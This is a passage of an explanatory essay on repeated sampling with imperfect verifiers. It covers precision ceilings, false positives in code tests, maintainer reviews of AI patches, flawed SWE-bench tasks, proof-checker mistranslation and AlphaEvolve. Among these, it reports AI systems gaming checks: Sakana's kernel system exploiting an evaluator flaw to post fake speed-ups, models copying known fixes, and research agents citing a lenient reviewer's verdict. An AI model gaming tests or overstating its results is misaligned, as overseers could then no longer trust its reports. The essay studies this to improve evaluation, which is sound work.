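Sumner also made the choices that no test could settle. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed a lot of temporary code, and to keep the Rust version as close to the Zig as possible and tidy it later, so that people who knew the old code could still maintain the new one. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That estimate is hard to check, and Sumner admits that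 the team would never have attempted it that way.

After the port had passed all the tests, users and developers found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port but no longer did. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that registered a file for automatic reloading was inside a safety check. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust removes this kind of check from the finished product, so the file was never registered. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner says all 19 regressions have since been fixed.

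The team added more checks after the merge, including a program that continuously feeds random input to Bun's parsers. When it finds a crash, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. By early July the program had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. The general release of Bun still needed Sumner's approval.

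## How far can repeated sampling go when the verifier makes mistakes?

Bun's tests missed 19 regressions even though the port gave faulty code few chances to pass by luck. A scaffold that keeps sampling until something passes gives wrong answers many more chances. An extra sample may be the pool's first correct answer or a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

### How fast coverage grows

Brown and colleagues made the optimistic case for repeated sampling. Besides the MATH problems on which voting levelled off, they tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling from a cheaper model could also save money. In the same scaffold, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6%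 and cost $10.80 for the whole set, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% and cost $39.

These figures measure coverage, so 56% is what a perfect selector would achieve. For 11.3% of the bugs, the same patch could pass the benchmark's hidden tests on one run and fail them on the next. Leaving those bugs out gave similar results.

Coverage kept rising on most tasks for as long as sampling continued, up to 10,000 samples per problem, but each further gain took many more samples. On a single problem, progress should be much faster, because each new sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to uneven difficulty. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set half the time. Ten tries then leave only 0.1% of the problems unsolved. If its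 success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it still solves half the problems on one try, but ten tries leave 9% unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. The easy problems are soon solved, so further progress depends on those the model almost never solves.

In real data, differences in difficulty between problems greatly reduce coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on MATH. If every problem were equally hard, it would reach 96% coverage in ten samples. Using the model's actual success rate on each problem, Iyengar calculated 61%. Some problems may be out of reach. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 tries.

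### The precision ceiling

Suppose the verifier makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The scaffold draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the task counts as a failure.

The chance that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it is

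a = tp

The chance that the verifier accepts a sample, correct or not, is

s = a + f(1 − p)

A share a/s of accepted samples is therefore correct. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N samples is 1 − (1 − s)^N, by the same reasoning as for coverage. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that this formula is exact if the samples for a given task are independent. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. More samples make the scaffold more likely to have something to submit, but they don't change the share of accepted samples that are correct.

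Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones, and a task that the model solves 10% of the time. Then a = 0.095 and s = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14, so the ceiling is 0.095/0.14, or 68%. Ten samples give 53% success, compared with 65% coverage. The table applies the same verifier to tasks of different difficulty:

| Chance that one sample is correct | Coverage, 10 samples | Success, 10 samples | Coverage, 100 samples | Success, 100 samples | Ceiling |
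|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 52.8% | 100.0% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 63.4% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but its approval is much less reliable on hard tasks. On tasks that the model solves half the time, 95% of accepted answers are correct, compared with only 16% on tasks that it solves 1% of the time. People most want to draw many samples on the hard tasks, since easy tasks don't need them.

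This is because the verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by t/f, which is 19 here. At p = 0.01, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. To reach a ceiling of 90% on such a task, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand wrong samples. Halving the false acceptances would raise the ceiling from 16% to 28%, while accepting every correct sample would raise it only to 17%.

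Real verifiers may do even worse on hard tasks, because t can fall along with p. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer more than 4,000 questions and judge one another's answers. The judges recognised correct answers less often on hard questions, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

False acceptances can do further damage when a system reuses the answers it keeps. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models with their own checked solutions, derives the same pattern, in which the share of wrong answers rises as a model's success rate falls. It adds that drawing very many samples lets more solutions with a tiny pass rate enter the training data. *NOVA* (2026) considers systems that store accepted discoveries and use them to generate new ones. If f stays fixed while new discoveries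 become rarer, invalid results can enter the store faster than valid ones, and the system may then produce more results like them. The remedy is to check more carefully as discoveries get harder, which takes more resources for each one.

### When the ceiling doesn't matter

A verifier with no false positives has no such ceiling. If f = 0, then a = s, every accepted sample is correct, and success approaches 100% on any task where the model can produce a correct answer that the verifier accepts. Proof checkers are the standard example, at least when the question is whether a proof establishes a given formal statement.

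A verifier that never accepts wrong answers can reject many correct ones and still work well. If it accepts only half of the correct samples, roughly twice as many samples are needed. More sampling fails only when the verifier rejects every correct answer the model produces. Brown and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in AlphaCode's collection of contest problems. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests, often because the problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one.

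Drawing only a few samples can also make false positives unimportant. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples. With f = 0.001 and ten samples, the loss is at most one percentage point. With a thousand samples, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Each task has its own ceiling, so success across a whole set of tasks may keep rising for a long time. When Iyengar ran 80,403 contest programs against the problems' public tests, no wrong programs passed on most problems, but many passed on a few. More samples can keep helping on the well-tested problems after success on the others has stalled.

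### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit of repeated sampling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had since written much larger test suites. The original tests acted as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the larger suite. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise.

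One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other false positives mishandled an empty input, dropped repeated items or ran too slowly on large numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling against those tests, no matter how many samples it draws. These models are all outdated now, but the same limit applies to any pair of models. If the stronger one's success rate on a single try is higher than the share of the weaker one's passing programs that are correct, resampling can't close the gap.

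Weak models can still gain a lot from checking. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between their accepted answers was 76% smaller than the gap without filtering. The ceiling also depends heavily on the tests. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, poor tests on a subset of the exercises caused most of the effect. People wrote the HumanEval and MBPP tests, so a coding agent that has to write its own may face a lower ceiling.

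### When a wrong answer has a cost

A wrong answer and no answer lower a success rate equally. In practice, a bug that passes the tests can do far more harm than an unsolved task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a system one point for submitting a correct program, nothing for submitting none, and a penalty for submitting a wrong one. The system kept sampling until a program passed the tests or it reached a limit, with no penalty for computation.

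They also built a simple model of the problem, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The results change quickly from one attempt to the next:

| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Share of them that are hard | Share of programs passing on this attempt that are wrong |
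|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 62% |

The system usually produces a passing program for easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third isn't. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it is best not to attempt the tasks at all.

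The experiments with real samples gave similar results. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. At lower penalties, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts because their share of wrong submissions rose only gradually. The researchers couldn't identify why. They also had no data on what bugs cost in practice, so their results show how the best limit depends on the penalty, but not which penalty a given company should use.

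False positives were also more poorly written. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to follow simple rules on naming, line length or comments. Across all the models, false positives, which passed only the original tests, broke these rules more often than correct programs did. This may be partly because false positives come disproportionately from hard exercises. Either way, whoever maintains the code gets a worse program than the test result suggests.

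### Do stronger models fool verifiers more often?

Using the same programs, Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of the earlier finding, though Iyengar calls it a replication. The two papers use different measures. Iyengar's rate is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues compared models by the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes.

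Both can be true at once. The example below uses Iyengar's two rates with invented success rates of 10% and 85%, and tests that accept every correct program:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 135 | 465 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
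| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 5.2% |

The stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests about twenty times as often as the weaker model's, probably because many of them fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite omits. But the stronger model writes so few wrong programs that its passing programs are still more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that judging models also caught strong models' errors less often than weak models' errors.

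When a verifier gives a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer passes, and the results can depend on whether every model gets the same threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers to MATH-500 problems from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would give.

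The larger model's answers tended to score higher whether they were right or wrong. If all its scores were 0.1 higher than the smaller model's, a threshold of 0.7 would be too lenient for the larger model, and raising it to 0.8 would restore the original balance. Iyengar therefore attributes the rise in false positives for scored verifiers to calibration, or how the threshold is set for each model.

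The results of Stroebl and colleagues still hold despite this. Their tests gave only a pass or a fail, so there was no threshold to adjust, and the only remedy was better tests. The precision ceiling also remains after recalibration. If two models have the same t and f after their thresholds are adjusted, the one with the lower success rate still has the lower ceiling. The evidence for recalibration comes from only two models of the same family on one set of problems. Anyone who replaces the model behind a scaffold should measure the verifier's errors again, which requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

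### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

A fixed budget can pay for more samples, a stronger model or more careful checking. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that under realistic budgets, models that return a bare score were more efficient verifiers than models that reason before giving a verdict. The best division still depends on the task. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that makes this choice using a small trial:

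1. Someone collects tasks with known answers, and each model generates a few dozen samples per task.
2. The planner estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how far different models fail on the same tasks.
3. It uses the success formula to predict the result of each possible plan, such as three samples from a small model with one check each.
4. It picks the plan with the highest predicted success within the budget.

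A fixed filtering rule can fail because the best threshold depends on the number of rollouts. With one rollout, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but this fell to 25.1% when the scaffold submitted a patch only if a trained scorer gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. The success formula predicts this kind of loss. With N = 1 it reduces to tp, which can't exceed p, because the verifier can reject a correct patch when there is no other patch to submit. The planner used no filter for one rollout, a lenient one for two and a stricter one from four onwards. If wrong patches carried a penalty, however, filtering a single rollout could be worthwhile.

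Adding a second model often helps less than expected. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B failed independently on MATH, mixing their samples would add about 5 percentage points. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because both models did poorly on many of the same problems. Even a collection of 175 coding systems left 26 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified unfixed.

Stopping once the verifier accepts a sample is an improvement that takes fewer resources. Choosing at random among more accepted samples can't raise the chance of success on that task. On contest problems, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the sampling budget with little change in the success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

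Across the settings Iyengar tested, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan chosen with hindsight, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The rule "use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, mainly because small budgets didn't cover even one sample from that model, so there was no answer to submit. Few people would follow the rule that literally. With real tests on contest problems, SPLIT's advantage over the same rule was only 0.3 points and could have been chance. When a sample from a large model used little more of the budget than one from a small model, the simple rule did better by about half a point.

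A version of SPLIT that assumed the patch scorer was equally reliable on every bug lost 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 for one that let its reliability vary. SPLIT was better at ranking plans than at predicting their exact results. A simple curve fitted to the early samples predicted coverage slightly better, with an average error of 2.6 points against SPLIT's 3.3. The curve was also more accurate when the scaffold submitted the highest-scoring patch. All these forecasts need a trial that resembles later use. When a small trial contained only the oldest coding systems, every method badly underestimated the newer ones.

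## Would a person have accepted what the verifier accepted?

The false positives that Stroebl and colleagues counted were programs that passed one set of tests but failed a larger one. A person can also object to things that neither set measures. The maintainers of a software project have to read new code, document it and change it later, so they may reject a patch that fully fixes the reported bug. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with the judgments of human reviewers.

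### Working patches that still needed repairs

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. They had also written tests for their solutions. The agent couldn't see these tests, and its patches passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and found none that its project could merge without substantial extra work.

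The table counts the faults they found. METR didn't try the automatic checks in the last column, but each could plausibly catch some of the faults beside it.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 | More tests |
| Too few tests supplied with the patch | 10 | 4 | A tool that records which lines the tests run |
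| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 | A program for missing pages, a judging model for poor ones |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 | Standard formatting and type checkers |
| Code hard to read, brittle or otherwise poor | 7 | 2 | A judging model with a checklist, in part |

Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. Four patches are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, a scaffold that draws more samples and filters them by these tests will submit more patches that work, without improving their documentation or style.

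One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 tests and did the same job as the human-written one. However, it didn't use the project's existing counting function, and it added unnecessary type checks. Passing the tests was a sign of useful work, but a person would still have to make the patch acceptable. METR guessed that this would take 15 minutes for this patch and an average of 26 minutes across the four patches that passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

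METR's staff made these judgements themselves by comparing each patch with the developers' solution. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, so a less demanding project might have merged some of the patches.

### Maintainers who didn't know the author

The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers to review the patches (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-benchVerified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. Its main analysis uses the maintainers' decisions only for patches that passed the hidden tests and counts every patch that failed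 them as rejected.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

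The adjustment is rough, because it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches by chance as often as they reject good human ones. But the gap also appears under a looser criterion. The maintainers estimated how far each patch had come towards something they would merge, and about 85% of the human patches had come at least 80% of the way. By that standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. Minor objections to final details, which also led maintainers to reject some human patches, therefore can't explain most of the gap.

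The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the bug, it broke other code, or the code was poor. More tests could catch most faults of the first two kinds. Poor code is harder to detect automatically, and it was often the deciding fault in the later models' patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because most of the newly passing ones failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

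A rubric like the ones Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude write could cover some of these complaints. An agent that explores the project could find an existing counting function and list its use as a requirement. The agent would have more trouble with questions on which qualified people disagree, and the 15 rejected human patches suggest that there are many. The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, so part of the pytest gap may reflect a strict reviewer.

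METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates because most of the benchmark's problems are similar in length.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch until the maintainer is satisfied. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. Models have improved since September 2025, so the rejection rates may be out of date. The tests still don't measure readability, though, so a scaffold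 that selects by tests alone doesn't favor the more readable of two working patches.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

Tests can also reject work that a person would accept. In 2024, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by asking engineers to remove unfair problems from an earlier set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair problems remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked any faults they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

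That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests can make even a strong model fail repeatedly, so they should be more common in this group. If the other 362 problems were sound, the rate for the full set of 500 would be about 16%. The real rate may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit those problems in the same way.

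In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required a detail of the solution that a good programmer had no reason to choose. One problem was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type information when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests begin by importing a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before its behavior is tested. In another 26, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. For example, a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate faults. The benchmark's description mentions one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven problems had other defects.

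Drawing more samples helps little with such a test, because the scaffold discards correct patches until one happens to match the hidden detail. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage. The tests for one problem in Django, a web framework, require an edit_only parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A person reading those patches might have accepted them too, but would also have accepted solutions that didn't depend on having memorized the answer.

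METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at particular failed patches, many of which were wrong. METR also hadn't chosen its 31 patches at random. If the tests wrongly reject more patches than METR assumed, the models' maintainer scores should be somewhat higher, and the gap between the tests' and the maintainers' verdicts is a little smaller than reported.

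OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 broken. In the other, five engineers judged every flagged task and found 249 broken. These counts are 27% and 34% of the public tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of all the public tasks, though it leaves out any broken ones that the filter missed.

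A "broken" task may have tests that accept wrong solutions or tests that reject correct ones. The engineers faulted tests for leniency more often than the agents did. In 9.4% of the tasks, the most common fault the engineers named was tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, while in the agent-led review, the figure was 4.1%. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks that the models passed through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

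*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which may explain the lower figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories. METR had to exclude several attempts in its 2025 study for a similar reason. Running the patch can't expose this kind of copying because the copied fix is correct, so a reviewer has to read the record of how the agent got it.

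### Research that an AI reviewer and its human judges both rejected

Research tasks may have no hidden tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers by human researchers, then asked researchers who had written them to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

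The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The human authors considered the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable but scored the finished papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence. One agent tried a few possible warning signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

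The scaffold's verifier was a separate copy of the model that read each finished draft as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to try a different approach. The verifier's long lists mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

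The agreement between the AI reviewer and the human authors is weak evidence of the reviewer's accuracy. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed just as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point, and note that the reviewer was too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the humans rejected outright. A useful selector would also have to recognise a good paper, and neither run produced one. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, a fault that a very short program could have caught without an expert.

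Two questions are a tiny sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as the paper discloses. However, another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, failed in much the same ways.

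Ordinary peer review would have been a weak alternative. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also curate whole studies by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances.

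### The fastest program in the archive

Speed seems like a safe criterion because a computer can measure it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. The system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels. It then improved the kernels over many rounds, keeping those that its evaluator marked as correct and fast. Sakana said that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and produced kernels faster than PyTorch on about 75%. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's boldest claim, the gains given in the title.

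Outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't confirm the speed-ups. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. Within days, Sakana admitted that a flaw in its evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The evaluator then recorded a very high speed for a program without confirming that it worked.

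Selecting the fastest candidate makes such a flaw much more harmful, just as best-of-n picks out the rare solutions that a scorer badly overrates. If one kernel in a hundred exploits the flaw and appears fifty times faster than any kernel that doesn't, the fastest of 500 will almost certainly be one that exploits it. Sakana's scaffold ranked a hundredfold gain over a mature library as the best result so far, but an experienced programmer would probably have taken it as a reason to look for a mistake.

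Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), found that faulty kernels could also pass the checks of KernelBench, an existing benchmark, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduced a stricter evaluator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels before comparing its own system with it. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct for signs of gaming. If that kernel failed the review, they reviewed the next fastest, until one passed or none were left. This needs far fewer reviews than checking the whole archive.

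### What a proof checker leaves open

Proof checkers in mathematics are much stricter verifiers. They avoid the precision ceiling because, apart from bugs, they accept a proof only if it establishes a statement written in a formal language.

But someone has to translate the original question into the formal language. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Someone might carelessly translate this as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, for which p − q is at most 2." Any two different primes larger than N satisfy this if p is the smaller one, because p − q is then negative. The checker would be right to accept this trivial proof, even though it has nothing to do with twin primes. Requiring p to be larger than q fixes the translation.

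Contradictory assumptions are worse still, because any conclusion follows from them. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and the scaffold keeps whatever the checker accepts, selection will favour mistranslated theorems, since they are often much easier to prove than the real ones.

Checking the translation still takes far less reading than checking the proof, since the statement may be ten lines long and the proof ten thousand. The saving shrinks if the statement relies on definitions that the model invented, because a person must check those too. A mistake in a definition can change what the theorem means.

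In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, only some of them with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the text when a manuscript has such a proof, and follow the argument when it doesn't. Even at an hour per manuscript, reading just the main claims would take one person about 18 working weeks.

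The mathematician must then decide whether a result is new and useful to anyone. The authors who reviewed the papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues considered the same questions when they scored originality and significance. A proof checker checks for neither, so it would also accept 722 valid proofs that 722 different numbers are even.

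## Which choices still belong to people, and which have moved into the model?

A person who picks one of eight drafts sets a criterion, applies it and decides when to stop. Automated systems divide these jobs among several people and programs. Two other jobs are generating the candidates and accepting the result, which means putting it to use, for example by publishing an article or merging a patch. The table shows who does each job in five cases.

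| Case | Generates | Sets the criterion | Applies it | Decides to stop | Accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with eight drafts | Model | The person | The person | The person | The person |
| AlphaCode | Model | Problem setters, through their tests | Scaffold | Engineers, who fix the number of samples | The contest's server |
| Majority vote | Model | Whoever decides to count answers | Scaffold | Whoever sets the number of votes | Whoever uses the answer |
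| AlphaEvolve | Models | The user, in an evaluation program | Scaffold, by running that program | The user, through a target or a budget | The user |
| Coding agent | Model | The bug report, existing tests and often the model's own tests | Model and scaffold | Model, within a limit that people set | A reviewer, or a rule that lets some patches through |

In all four automated cases, programs now apply the selection criterion. People still make many of the other choices, but often before the search starts. DeepMind's engineers chose in advance how many programs AlphaCode would write, whereas Porr could have asked GPT-3 for a ninth draft if the first eight had been dull. In a majority vote, a person chooses the voting method but doesn't have to define a good answer, and the answer the model produces most often wins. The coding agent makes the most choices itself, since it may write a test that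 its own patch has to pass and then decide that the patch is finished.

### AlphaEvolve searches for what people can score

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves a program over many generations. Their diagram of it leaves the "What?" to a human and the "How?" to AlphaEvolve. The user writes an evaluation program, which takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a working starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The search then repeats five steps:

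1. The scaffold takes one earlier program from a database as a parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the parent.
4. The scaffold makes the change and runs the evaluation program on the result.
5. It stores the new program with its scores, so that the program can become a parent later.

In AlphaEvolve, unlike in AlphaCode, each score affects what the models are given next. The database keeps some variety among its programs, because a search that followed only the highest-scoring one could get stuck. Two Gemini models generate changes to the programs, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single candidate.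 To avoid wasting that time, the scaffold can try easy tests first and drop weak candidates early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The evaluation program scored each candidate search program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half values, which ruled out solutions that were only approximate.

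Saving one multiplication matters because the same method works on blocks of numbers inside a larger matrix. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying it at five levels takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly in this way. Someone who cared about running time might have chosen a different score, since a computer also spends time on additions and moving data.

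The evolved search program took 15 successive changes. Suppose each was the best of 64 attempts, a number invented for illustration. Each change would then represent 6 bits of selection, for a total of 90 bits from 960 programs. Choosing once from independent samples would require more than a billion billion billion of them to reach 90 bits. The comparison favors AlphaEvolve because it assumes that every change keeps its value after later ones, but it shows why a search that builds on its own results can succeed with only thousands of samples.

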